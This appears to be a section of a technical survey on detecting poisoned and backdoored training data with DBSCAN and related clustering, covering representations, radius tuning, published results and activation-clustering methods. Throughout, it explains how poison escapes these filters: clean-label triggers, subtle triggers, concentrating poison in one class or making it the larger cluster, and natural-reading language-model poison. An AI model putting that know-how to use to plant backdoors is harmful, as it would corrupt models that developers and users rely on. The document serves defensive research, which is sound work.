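The UMAP documentation's *Using UMAP for Clustering* compares PCA and UMAP on MNIST, using HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that doesn't need one fixed radius. HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of the images to clusters after PCA had reduced them from 784 to 50 dimensions, and labelled the rest noise. It assigned 99% after UMAP had reduced them to two dimensions, and the clusters matched the digits well. Herrmann and colleagues also found that running UMAP first improved DBSCAN's clusters and made the choice of settings matter less.

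For a filter that treats isolation as evidence of poison, however, UMAP has a serious drawback. It gives the connection from point i to a neighbour at distance d the weight

exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and σᵢ adjusts the scale to the local spacing. For the nearest neighbour itself, d equals ρᵢ and the weight is 1, however far away it is.

In the earlier example on a line, the nearest neighbour of the noise point at 2.0 was another injected point, at 3.0. UMAP would give that connection the same full weight as a connection between two points 0.05 apart. UMAP might then pull the isolated point into a cluster.

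According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* in UMAP's documentation, UMAP "does not preserve density well". It can also split one cluster into several. If it split a clean class in two, the largest-cluster rule would discard the smaller part. DBSCAN's clusters may still be useful after UMAP, but a point's isolation is no longer good evidence that the original example was unusual. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) uses UMAP before DBSCAN but adds a separate test to decide which clusters are poisoned.

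### Representations from a network trained on the suspect data

A neural network converts each input into a series of internal representations before it chooses a class. Defenders often use the last of these, taken from the final hidden layer. According to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), earlier work found that clean and poisoned examples differed most clearly in this layer.

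Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, showed how much such a representation can help. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding backdoored images with false labels. For each class, they found the direction in which the network's representations varied most, removed the images that lay farthest from the average along it, and retrained. This removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them, but the same procedure failed when applied to the pixels.

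Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which tends to strengthen any signal that predicts the label, as a trigger does almost perfectly. But even in the network's representation, the lengths of the poisoned images' vectors overlapped substantially with those of clean images. DBSCAN might therefore miss a difference that is clear in one direction, because an ordinary distance adds up the differences in all directions.

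Rare poison is harder to find this way. Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates the clean and poisoned groups if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at a poisoned fraction of 5%, and about 24σ apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller gaps.

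The distances also depend on whether the network was trained with labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the labels and another without them. With labels, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster, under both a BadNets attack and a clean-label attack. Without labels, they lay close to clean images of their true class.

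These two representations need different filters. Training with labels can make backdoored images form a dense cluster, so the defender must discard whole clusters as well as noise points. In the representation learned without labels, a BadNets image lies among images of its true class but has a different label, and Curie detects this mismatch. A clean-label image has the same label as its neighbours, so it would pass this filter.

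### The circularity, and attempts to avoid it

Using a network trained on the suspect data is circular, since the poison helps shape the representation used to find it. Poisoned examples separate from clean ones because the network has learned the trigger, which the defender wanted to prevent. This is acceptable if the defender discards that network and trains another on the filtered data. But a harmful trigger may not dominate the representation. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) found that in speech models trained on several tasks, examples grouped mainly by task and poisoned ones were not directly separable.

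Training without labels doesn't fully solve the problem. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that a network can learn a trigger from unlabelled images. Many label-free methods make two altered versions of an image and train the network to represent them alike. The paper suggests that a rigid trigger changes little between the two versions, so the network can easily match them by detecting the trigger.

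Another option is a model trained on other data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to flag images that don't fit their labels. An attacker who poisons only the suspect dataset can't alter CLIP itself. But in clean-label poisoning the images do fit their labels, so the method also uses a model trained on the suspect dataset, and the poison can influence that part of the detection.

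The outside model may also have a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a web dataset used to train CLIP models. They suspected these pictures had created an accidental backdoor and recovered a trigger pattern from a publicly released model. Adding the pattern to test images changed the model's classification as intended 98.9% of the time.

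### How the sample changes the density

The same study also trained CLIP models on deliberately poisoned data and found that backdoored images had unusually sparse neighbourhoods. When the trigger was a small patch and 0.01% of the data was poisoned, the distance to a nearby neighbour, such as the 16th nearest, was larger for a random poisoned image than for a random clean one 99.8% of the time.

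This sparsity depended on how the researchers sampled the data. They measured distances within random batches of 1,024 images. At that poisoned fraction, only about one batch in ten would contain a poisoned image, and its neighbours would almost always be clean images far away in the representation. But the full dataset of about 2.3 million images contained about 230 poisoned ones, which clustered tightly together. DBSCAN could label one of these images as noise in a small batch and as a core point in the full dataset, even though its representation was the same in both.

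The choice of image network mattered too. For a clean-label backdoor, the same distance test ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 97% of the time with ResNet-50 and 69% with ViT-B/16. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on ResNet-50 and only 19% on ViT-B/16, which fits the idea that a network must learn a trigger before the trigger shows up in its representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a different trigger succeeded only 12% of the time on ViT-B/16, yet the test ranked its images correctly 98% of the time.

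### Representations for language-model training data

Recent work on language models compares internal states with gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to fit an example better. A gradient depends on both the question and the desired answer, so it includes information about the label, as Curie's extra coordinate does.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on question-answering data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. On one dataset, WebQA, clustering internal states found all the poison but had an F1 score of only about 0.5, which implies that it removed roughly two clean examples for every poisoned one. Clustering gradients missed about 11% of the poison but removed almost no clean examples, for an F1 score of about 0.94. Both filters reduced the attack's success rate on WebQA to zero, so the examples that gradient clustering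 missed were too few to preserve the backdoor.

All these attacks trained the model to add the same misleading text to its answers. Poison that reads like ordinary material is harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies poisoned question-and-answer pairs that fit their subject and contain nothing garbled or openly harmful. It tests three text anomaly detectors, including two that learn their own representations, and a language model that judges each example's quality. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

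## Setting the radius, and what tests of the filter found

After choosing a representation, the defender must set DBSCAN's radius and minPts. The radius is harder to choose, and a bad radius can make the filter keep the poison and discard the clean data.

### Too small and too large

The earlier example on a line had ten clean points, spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 0.9, and injected points at 0.42, 2.0, 3.0, 3.05 and 3.1. The table shows what the largest-cluster rule does at three radii, with minPts still at 3.

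| Radius | Largest cluster | Clean points removed | Poisoned points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | three injected points near 3 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.15 | ten clean points and the injected point at 0.42 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| 1.15 | all fifteen points | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

At a radius of 0.06, the clean points have too few neighbours and become noise, while the tighter group near 3 is the only cluster. At a radius of 1.15, the injected point at 2.0 is a neighbour of both the clean point at 0.9 and the group near 3, so it joins them into one cluster.

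Any radius from 0.1 to just under 1.1 gives the same result as 0.15, so the defender has plenty of room for error, but data with many irrelevant features may leave almost none. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the average distance from a clean point to a poisoned point was less than 0.3% greater than the average distance to another clean point.

A higher minPts can make up for a radius that is slightly too large. At a radius of 1.15, the point at 2.0 has five points in its neighbourhood, counting itself. If minPts is 6, it is no longer a core point and can't connect the two groups. The filter still keeps it as a border point of the clean cluster, but removes the three points near 3.

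### Reading the radius from a plot

All four designers of DBSCAN helped write *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (Schubert, Sander and colleagues, 2017), which gives advice on both settings. They consider minPts the easier one to set. The usual default is 4 for two-dimensional data, and another rule of thumb is twice the number of dimensions. They suggest trying higher values if the data is noisy, very large or high-dimensional, or contains many duplicates.

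With minPts fixed, the defender can look for a radius in the data:

1. For every point, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is minPts − 1 (because DBSCAN counts the point itself).
2. Sort these distances from largest to smallest and plot them.
3. Find the bend where the curve stops falling steeply, and use the distance at that bend as the radius.

In the example on a line, k is 2. The sorted distances are 1.05, then 0.2 twice, 0.1 ten times, 0.08 and 0.05. The steep fall ends at 0.2, and a radius of 0.2 works well. But only the injected point at 2.0 stands out in this plot. The three points near 3 have distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, which look like those of the clean points. The plot can help the defender choose a radius that isolates scattered poison, but it doesn't reveal poison that forms a tight group.

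Real plots may not have an obvious bend. Schubert and colleagues saw no clear bend at first when they tried the method on Household, a public dataset with seven features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100,000. After enlarging part of the plot, they judged that the radius should be between 500 and 2,000, and added that lower values usually work better. The plot looked much the same for k = 4, 13 and 99, which supports their view that minPts often matters little.

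They also list warning signs of a bad radius. Noise should usually make up 1% to 30% of the data. If the largest cluster holds more than 20% to 50% of the clustered points, they recommend a smaller radius or a method that examines several densities. This advice is for people exploring data, who learn little from one huge cluster. A defender who filters each class separately usually wants one huge cluster, so the second warning sign would appear even when the filter works perfectly. The defender has no simple way to tell a cluster that contains all the clean data from one that has also absorbed the poison.

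### Searching on clean data

A defender with some trusted examples can choose settings that put them all in one cluster. In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) try many combinations of radius and minPts on data they know to be normal. They choose a combination with a fairly small radius and a moderate minPts from those that put all the data in a single cluster.

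This search finds the smallest radius that holds the clean data together. Because the trusted data contains no poison, the search can't find the radius at which the cluster would start to include poisoned data, which is a good reason to prefer the small end of the range.

The size of the trusted sample also affects the radius. Suppose the clean data fills a two-dimensional region evenly and the defender trusts only 1% of it. Points in the trusted sample will be about ten times as far apart as points in the full dataset, so a radius that just connects the sample will be about ten times as large as necessary. In ten dimensions, the radius would be only about 1.6 times as large as necessary, because spacing changes more slowly with the number of points.

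### Tuning to an assumed amount of poison

Ding and colleagues set the radius without trusted data. They fix minPts at a small number and adjust the radius until the largest cluster has n − z points, where n is the size of the dataset and z is the number of points the defender believes are poisoned.

The defender can search for the radius by trying a value, checking whether the largest cluster is too big or too small, and narrowing the range. This works because core points remain core points as the radius grows, and clusters expand or merge. The largest cluster therefore never loses members, except border points that could belong to either of two clusters.

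However, the cluster may not have exactly the desired size at any radius. In the example on a line, five of the fifteen points are poisoned, so the target is 10, but the cluster's size jumps from 3 to 11 and then to 15 as the radius grows. Schubert and colleagues found a big jump in a larger dataset, Household, where the largest cluster grew from 40% of the data to 95% at a radius of about 3,500. They traced the jump to the low precision of the measurements, which made many distances identical.

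More importantly, a defender rarely knows z. Suppose 50 of 1,000 points are poisoned and the filter can hit its target size exactly. The table gives the best possible result for three guesses at z.

| Assumed number of poisoned points | Points kept | Best possible result | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 30 poisoned points remain | 0.57 |
| 50 | 950 | no mistakes | 1.00 |
| 100 | 900 | 50 clean points lost | 0.67 |

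These are the best results any filter could achieve by removing that many points. If the defender assumes 100 poisoned points, the filter discards at least 50 clean ones, and if the defender assumes 20, it keeps at least 30 poisoned ones. Guessing too high will often be safer, because losing 50 of 950 clean examples may barely affect the model, while 30 well-placed poisoned ones could do serious damage. But the lost examples won't be random, because the defender has to reduce the radius to shrink the cluster, which tends to cut off the clean examples with the fewest neighbours.

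Because Ding and colleagues filter each class separately, the defender also has to guess how many poisoned points are in each class. Suppose the defender correctly expects 50 poisoned points but assumes 25 in each of two classes. If the attacker puts all 50 in one class, the filter leaves at least 25 of them in the training set and removes 25 clean points from the other class.

The defender could look for a range of radii over which the largest cluster stays the same size, instead of relying on a guess. In the example on a line, this cluster has 11 points at every radius from 0.1 to just under 1.1, which suggests a real gap between it and everything else. A guess that leads to a radius outside this range would make the result worse. If the data has no such range, the defender has little evidence for choosing one radius over another.

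### When density varies within a class

A single radius can fail even if the defender knows exactly which points are poisoned. Suppose a class has 101 clean points spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 10, and ten rarer clean examples at each whole number from 11 to 20. An attacker adds three points at −0.5, −0.55 and −0.6. MinPts is set to 3.

| Radius | Clean points removed | Poisoned points removed |
|---|---|---|
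| 0.3 | 10 of 111 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 10 of 111 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.05 | 0 of 111 | 0 of 3 |

The nearest poisoned point is 0.5 from the dense part of the class, while the rarer clean examples are 1 apart. A radius large enough to keep those examples also keeps the poison. At a radius of 0.7, the filter keeps the poison and removes the rarer clean examples.

Two relatives of DBSCAN look at many densities instead of one. OPTICS, from 1999, puts the points in an order that reveals clusters at different radii. For each point p, it finds the core distance, which is the smallest radius at which p would be a core point. The reachability distance of another point o from p is then

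max(core distance of p, distance from p to o).

OPTICS repeatedly moves to the unvisited point with the smallest reachability distance from any point already visited, and records that distance. In a plot of the recorded distances, clusters appear as valleys. A horizontal line across the plot gives roughly the clusters DBSCAN would find with the line's height as its radius.

For the example above, the plot would have a long valley at about 0.1, a spike at 0.5 followed by a short dip for the poison, and then a plateau at 1 for the rarer clean examples. Someone looking at the plot would see all three groups but could not tell from it that the short dip is poison and the plateau is clean data. Schubert and colleagues also note that these plots are impractical to inspect by eye for large datasets.

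HDBSCAN* (often written without the asterisk) builds the hierarchy of clusters that DBSCAN would find as the radius changes, then selects the clusters that persist over a wide range of densities. The user sets a minimum cluster size instead of a radius. The method has no border points, so it avoids DBSCAN's ambiguity over which cluster a border point joins.

HDBSCAN* can find a dense cluster and a sparse one in the same dataset, but the largest-cluster rule still discards one of them, even if both are clean. According to Schubert and colleagues, OPTICS and HDBSCAN* are easier to use than DBSCAN in high dimensions but still work less well when the distances between points become nearly equal.

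*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) uses the largest cluster as a reference but does not automatically treat every smaller one as poison. It looks for backdoors in a neural network that detects computer intrusions. It calculates how much each input feature contributed to each of the network's predictions, reduces these contributions to fewer dimensions, and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It then compares each feature's average contribution in the smaller clusters with its average in the largest, which it takes as typical behaviour. A large difference suggests that the network is responding to a trigger.

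### How long the filter takes

DBSCAN searches for the neighbours of every point. If each search checks the whole dataset of n points, the running time grows with n². The 1996 paper estimated that an index, which lets the program skip distant parts of the data, would reduce the average running time to about n log n.

Gan and Tao called this estimate a "mis-claim" in *DBSCAN Revisited* (2015). If all the points lie within the radius of one another, every search returns all n points, so the searches return n² points in total with any index. They also proved that with three or more dimensions, an exact method needs time proportional to at least n^(4/3), unless certain well-studied geometry problems have faster solutions than specialists believed possible. For a million points, leaving out constant factors, n log n is about 20 million steps, n^(4/3) is 100 million and n² is a trillion.

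Gan and Tao concluded that exact DBSCAN is impractical for large datasets and offered an approximate version whose expected running time grows in proportion to n. It allows a small tolerance, ρ (unrelated to the doubling dimension), so its clusters are at least as large as those DBSCAN finds with radius ε and no larger than those DBSCAN finds with radius ε(1 + ρ). The approximation loses little for sanitization because, with a tolerance of 0.001, poison that is separate from the clean cluster at 1.001 times the chosen radius remains separate.

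Schubert and colleagues agreed that the n log n figure had no proof and that people should stop repeating it. They also accepted the new lower bound but objected to the word "intractable". They wrote that people already knew about the n² worst case, and that indexes often make DBSCAN much faster in practice when the radius is small.

Schubert and colleagues also objected to the radii in Gan and Tao's experiments. On the Household dataset, the smallest radius Gan and Tao tried, 5,000, put more than 99% of the data in one cluster. Schubert and colleagues preferred 100 to 500. In their own experiments, the original DBSCAN algorithm was competitive when it had sensible settings and a good index. The approximate version works only with ordinary straight-line distances, and the number of neighbouring grid cells it might have to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

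The reply is convincing for general clustering, since few people would want a cluster containing 99% of their data. But a sanitization filter is often meant to produce one. Its radius has to be large enough to connect the sparser clean examples, so points in denser places may have many neighbours. The slow cases that Gan and Tao studied are therefore more relevant to this use than to most others.

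Memory can also run out. Schubert and colleagues note that scikit-learn's version finds and stores every neighbourhood before it forms any clusters. With 100,000 points and an average of 10,000 neighbours each, that means a billion entries, or about 8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. Tuning the radius requires further runs. Filtering each class separately reduces the number of pairs to compare, by a factor of about ten for ten equal classes.

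### Tests with support vector machines

Ding and colleagues tested their filter on synthetic data and three real datasets, and repeated every experiment 20 times. They set minPts to 5, after finding little difference between 3 and 10, and tuned the radius until the largest cluster had n − z points.

The tests used two attacks, neither of which takes DBSCAN into account. ALFA chooses which labels to flip by alternating between training an SVM and looking for the flips that would increase its errors most. MIN-MAX creates new points that a trained model fits badly.

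They compared DBSCAN with four other filters:

- The distance filter removes points far from the centre of their class.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the centres of the two classes.
- The loss filter removes points that a model trained on the suspect data fits badly.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes points that are far from their closest neighbours.

The tests also included a robust SVM, which limits the influence of badly fitting points on training, and an ordinary SVM with no protection. Each comparison used both straight and curved boundaries.

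The synthetic data consisted of 5,000 points for each of two classes, generated from random polynomial surfaces, and 30% of the points were used for training. One experiment kept the number of features at 100 and raised the degree of the polynomials from 25 to 65. Another kept the degree at 40 and varied the number of features between 50 and 200. The accuracy of most methods fell sharply as the degree rose. Changing the number of features had less effect.

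Ding and colleagues use the degree as a rough substitute for intrinsic dimension, which is hard to calculate, and conclude that the results agree with their theory. But a higher degree mainly lets a surface bend more. Heavy folding can make a surface seem to have more dimensions at the scale of the radius without necessarily changing the number of directions in which the data varies locally. The experiment shows that more complicated shapes are harder to defend, which is somewhat weaker than showing the effect of intrinsic dimension itself.

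Accuracy also fell for every defence as the poisoned fraction rose, but it was much more stable with DBSCAN than with the others. DBSCAN usually had the best F1 scores too. The loss and nearest-neighbour filters had F1 scores below 0.1 on the synthetic data, so they either found almost none of the poison or removed far too much clean data.

The real datasets were LETTER (1,520 examples, 16 features), MUSHROOMS (8,124 examples, 112 features) and SATIMAGE (2,236 examples, 36 features). The table shows the range of F1 scores as the amount of poisoned data rose from 4% to 10% of the clean data.

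| Dataset and attack | DBSCAN | Distance | Slab | Loss | Nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LETTER, ALFA | 1.00 | 0.39–0.60 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.70 | below 0.1 |
| LETTER, MIN-MAX | 1.00 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.19 | below 0.1 |
| MUSHROOMS, ALFA | 0.72–0.86 | 0.34–0.40 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 to 0.60 | below 0.1 |
| MUSHROOMS, MIN-MAX | 0.72–0.87 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.17–0.30 | below 0.1 to 0.37 | below 0.1 to 0.17 |
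| SATIMAGE, ALFA | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | below 0.1 | 0.41–0.71 | below 0.1 |
| SATIMAGE, MIN-MAX | 0.95–0.98 | 0.63–0.88 | below 0.1 | 0.34–0.52 | below 0.1 to 0.52 |

DBSCAN matched or beat every other filter in every case. It had an advantage over the nearest-neighbour filter even though both rely on local distances, probably because the poisoned points were close to one another, like the three points near 3 in the example on a line. On SATIMAGE under ALFA, simple distance from the class centre worked almost as well as DBSCAN, so that poison must have been fairly easy to find.

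DBSCAN had an important advantage in these tests, because tuning the largest cluster to n − z points relies on the true number of poisoned points, which a real defender would have to guess. The paper doesn't report how many points the other filters removed, so they may not have had the same advantage. That could explain some of the difference, but not scores below 0.1. If 100 of 1,100 points were poisoned and a filter removed only 55 points, all of them poisoned, its F1 would still be 0.71.

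If the filter removes exactly z points, it removes one clean point by mistake for every poisoned point it misses, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The score of 0.72 on MUSHROOMS therefore means that 28% of the poison stayed in the training set.

DBSCAN's score on MUSHROOMS rose from 0.72 at a poisoned fraction of 4% to 0.86 or 0.87 at 10%, but the filter missed nearly the same number of poisoned points each time. For every 1,000 clean examples, about 11 of 40 poisoned points remained at 4%, and 13 or 14 of 100 remained at 10%. The score rose because the missed points were a smaller share of the poison. One possible reason their number barely changed is that about 1% of the clean mushrooms are so isolated that the filter discards them before it discards the last of the poison.

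### A test on system calls

Zhang and colleagues tested DBSCAN in an intrusion detector that looks for attacks on a computer by monitoring system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. The detector represents each recording of these calls by how often each kind occurs. Its classifier, a one-class SVM, learns the boundary of normal behaviour from normal recordings alone. An attacker poisons it by slipping recordings of malicious activity into the training data.

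One dataset, ADFA-LD, has 833 normal recordings from a Linux server, and the researchers used three of its attack types. They made another dataset by running two database programs, CouchDB and MongoDB. For each program, they trained on 90% of the normal recordings and tested on the other 10% plus an equal number of malicious recordings, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The amount of poisoned data ranged from 5% to 20% of the clean training data.

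The attacker knew the classifier and chose malicious recordings in one of three ways. The nearest-first attack used those closest to the classifier's boundary, the furthest-first attack used those farthest from it, and the third was a version of ALFA adapted to one-class training. Furthest-first did the most damage, sometimes reducing accuracy to 0.5 with less than 10% of the training data poisoned.

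The search on clean data gave a radius of 0.3 and a minPts of 100 for both datasets. After filtering, accuracy returned close to its original level for every program and attack. When the malicious recordings came from an attack that adds a user account, accuracy was 0.85 before poisoning and 0.84 after filtering, a difference of one or two recordings out of about 166 in the test set. For another attack, accuracy was slightly higher after filtering than before poisoning, perhaps because the filter also removed some unusual normal recordings.

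With Ding and colleagues' minPts of 5, a handful of similar poisoned points can form a cluster. When minPts is 100, a group of fewer than 100 poisoned points can't form one without clean neighbours, so DBSCAN labels most small groups as noise. This works only if the clean data is very concentrated. CouchDB had only about 223 normal training recordings, so a core point needed nearly half of them within its radius.

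The filter also handles extra clusters differently. If DBSCAN finds one cluster, the filter removes the noise and continues, but if DBSCAN finds more than one, the filter raises an alarm and leaves the decision to an expert. This avoids automatically deleting a genuine but uncommon kind of behaviour. But an attacker who can insert 100 similar recordings could make work for the expert, even if none of the recordings ended up in the training set.

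The way the researchers selected the poison may have exaggerated the damage it did. ADFA-LD has only 91 recordings of the add-user attack. A balanced test set would use about 83 of them, leaving 8, but a poisoned fraction of 5% requires about 38. The researchers must have repeated some recordings or used the same ones for both poisoning and testing. If they used the same ones, the poisoned classifier had learned to accept some of the exact recordings in its test, which would make the harm look greater. This would affect the accuracy after filtering less, provided the filter removed the shared recordings. Whether it did is hard to check, because the paper reports accuracy but not how much poison the filter found.

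### How sensitive the result was to distance and radius

Zhang and colleagues repeated the add-user test with six distance measures and chose new settings for each.

| Distance measure | Radius | minPts | Result after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line) | 0.3 | 100 | accuracy steady at 0.84 |
| Cosine | 0.41 | 100 | about 0.84 |
| Manhattan | 0.71 | 60 | about 0.76 |
| Minkowski, order 3 | 0.31 | 100 | above the original for some small poisoned fractions |
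| Square | 0.21 | 100 | worked poorly |
| Cross-entropy | 0.81 | 60 | worked poorly |

They attribute the poor results for square distance and cross-entropy to the measures, which they say fail to capture how similar the recordings are. For square distance, the radius may be a simpler explanation. If square distance means the square of the Euclidean distance, as it usually does, a radius of 0.21 selects exactly the same neighbours as a Euclidean radius of √0.21, or about 0.46. The two rows would then describe the same filter with different radii, and increasing the radius from 0.3 to 0.46 would have been enough to make it fail. Both radii came from a search on clean data, which could not show the radius at which the poison would begin to join the cluster.

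Reducing the data to ten dimensions, with PCA or a similar method, made little difference overall. Accuracy fluctuated between 0.80 and 0.89 with PCA, while it stayed at 0.84 without reduction.

For each distance measure, Zhang and colleagues used the same settings on both datasets. They suggest that a defender with no clean data for a new program could reuse settings from an older one. That seems reasonable for similar recordings, but they tested only one server and two database programs. A program with more varied behaviour might need a larger radius, or might form several clusters and set off the alarm every time.

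### Tests on other models and data

Neither group tested an attacker who knew about the DBSCAN filter and designed poison to pass it. Their classifiers were SVMs trained on small datasets, most of which had a fairly narrow range of examples. The results therefore give little indication of how the filter would perform on the varied text or images used to train a large model. The tests of gradient clustering on language-model data in the previous section used larger models, but their attacks always added the same text.

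Newer studies also show the trade-off in choosing a radius, though they filter inputs or documents after training. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) checks images sent to a trained vision model. It hides progressively more of an image, records the model's representation each time, and clusters these representations with a density-based method such as DBSCAN. It uses the number of clusters to determine whether the image contains a trigger. It sets the radius for each image by multiplying a measure of the spacing among the first few representations by a chosen factor. Lowering the factor catches more triggers but also flags more clean images.

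A similar choice arises in retrieval systems, which find documents for a language model to use in its answers. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter using DBSCAN removed 48% of the clean documents retrieved from one collection, MS MARCO. With hierarchical clustering instead, raising a fixed distance threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of poison removed from 18% to 83%, but also the share of clean documents lost from 7% to 24%. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a DBSCAN filter was highly sensitive to the radius and ineffective at every value tested.

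## Deciding which clusters are poisoned

Removing noise points is not enough, because backdoored images often form a cluster of their own, as they did in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use an example to explain why this cluster forms. An attacker adds a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained network puts these pictures in the same class as genuine speed-limit signs, but it responds to the stop sign and sticker in the altered pictures and to the features of a speed-limit sign in the genuine ones. The two kinds of picture therefore form separate groups in the network's internal representation.

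Clustering can separate poisoned examples from clean ones, but it doesn't show which cluster is poisoned. Clean classes can also contain several clusters. A class of warning signs, for example, might include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. The defender has to judge each cluster by something else, such as its size, its effect on the network, or how well it fits data the defender already trusts.

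None of these tests helps if the clustering fails to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two may not be separated in the network's representation when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, has five steps:

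1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. For each class, reduce these activations to ten dimensions.
4. Use k-means to split the class into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The simplest way to decide is by relative size. K-means always produces two clusters, even if the class is clean, but clean classes tend to split fairly evenly. In poisoned classes, one cluster held nearly all the poison and the other nearly all the clean data. A defender who believes an attacker could poison at most 20% of a class can therefore treat any cluster smaller than that as poison.

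Chen and colleagues also tested two other ways to decide. The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each point, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A high average score suggests that the class really does contain two groups.

The other test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's examples. The score is the number of examples that the new network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests the labels are wrong.

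The table shows some of the results for handwritten digits and traffic signs.

| Class | Poisoned fraction of the class | Split by k-means | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 15/85 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Digit 0 | none | 47/53 | 0.08 | 15.2 |
| Digit 4 | none | 30/70 | 0.09 | 15.5 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 29/71 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | none | 45/55 | 0.09 | 5.8 |

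The poisoned warning signs and the clean 4s split in almost the same proportions and had the same silhouette score. Only reclassification distinguished them, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best automatic test. But it requires training another network, and it relies on the poison being mislabeled. The new network would usually assign clean-label poison to its given class, which is correct, so the test would miss it.

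Silhouette scores can also show when a clustering is poor. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) found negative scores when a filter called CUBE clustered poisoned question-and-answer data from WebQA. A negative average means many examples lie closer to another cluster than to their own. CUBE labelled many clean examples in this dataset as poisoned.

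### Where relative size fails

K-means chooses clusters that minimise the total squared distance between points and their cluster's centre. If one group is very small, splitting the large group may reduce this total more than separating the two groups would.

Suppose 975 clean examples are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and 25 poisoned examples all lie at 15. Putting the poison in its own cluster gives a total squared distance to the cluster centers of about 8,100. Splitting the clean data near the middle and grouping the poison with the right-hand half gives about 3,300. K-means minimizes this total, so it splits the clean data instead of isolating the poison. With 750 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, isolating the poison gives 6,250 and splitting the clean data gives about 10,000, so k-means isolates the poison. DBSCAN could separate the groups in both cases because they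 are 5 apart.

This may explain why Chen and colleagues preferred k-means. They found it faster and more accurate than DBSCAN, but poison made up roughly 10% or more of the target class in their tests.

Guo and colleagues tested activation clustering over a wider range. They added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to MNIST digits, mislabeled them, and judged clusters by relative size. They set the size limit using clean data, aiming to remove about 5% of it. The last column shows how often the method ranked a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

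| Poisoned fraction of the class | Poison found | Poison ranked above clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% | 56% |
| 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 9.6% | 40% | 76% |
| 18.6% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 35.9% | 0% | 99.8% |
| 55% | 0% | 0.1% |

At 2.5%, the method found none of the poison. At 35.9%, k-means separated the poison almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster was too large to count as suspicious. Raising the size limit would catch it, but a limit above 30% would also flag one of the two clusters of clean 4s in the earlier table.

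At 55%, the poison is the larger cluster, so any size limit that flagged the smaller cluster would remove the clean images and keep the poison. As in the earlier ten-class example, the attacker needs to poison only a small share of the whole dataset, about 11% here.

Having some trusted data doesn't solve this problem if the method still uses size to decide which group is poisoned. Guo and colleagues also tested SCAn, which uses verified clean examples to analyse how the images in a class vary, but then treats the smaller of two groups as poison. When 55% of the images in the class were poisoned, SCAn removed all the clean images and only 0.2% of the poisoned ones.

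### Testing what a cluster does to the network

CCA-UD, the method Guo and colleagues propose, makes the final decision by testing whether the features that distinguish a cluster can change the network's predictions for other images. The cluster's size does not affect this decision. The defender needs a small set of verified clean examples from every class. Guo and colleagues used 100 images drawn from all the classes.

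1. Train a network on the suspect data and record its internal representation of every example.
2. For each class, reduce these representations to two dimensions with UMAP.
3. Run DBSCAN on the result, with a radius of 0.8 and a minPts of 20.
4. Remove the noise points.
5. For each remaining cluster, average the original representations, before the reduction by UMAP.
6. Subtract the average representation of the verified examples in the same class. The result is the cluster's deviation.
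7. Add this deviation to the representation of each verified example from the other classes, and let the network's remaining layers classify the result.
8. Remove the cluster if enough of these examples change to the cluster's class.

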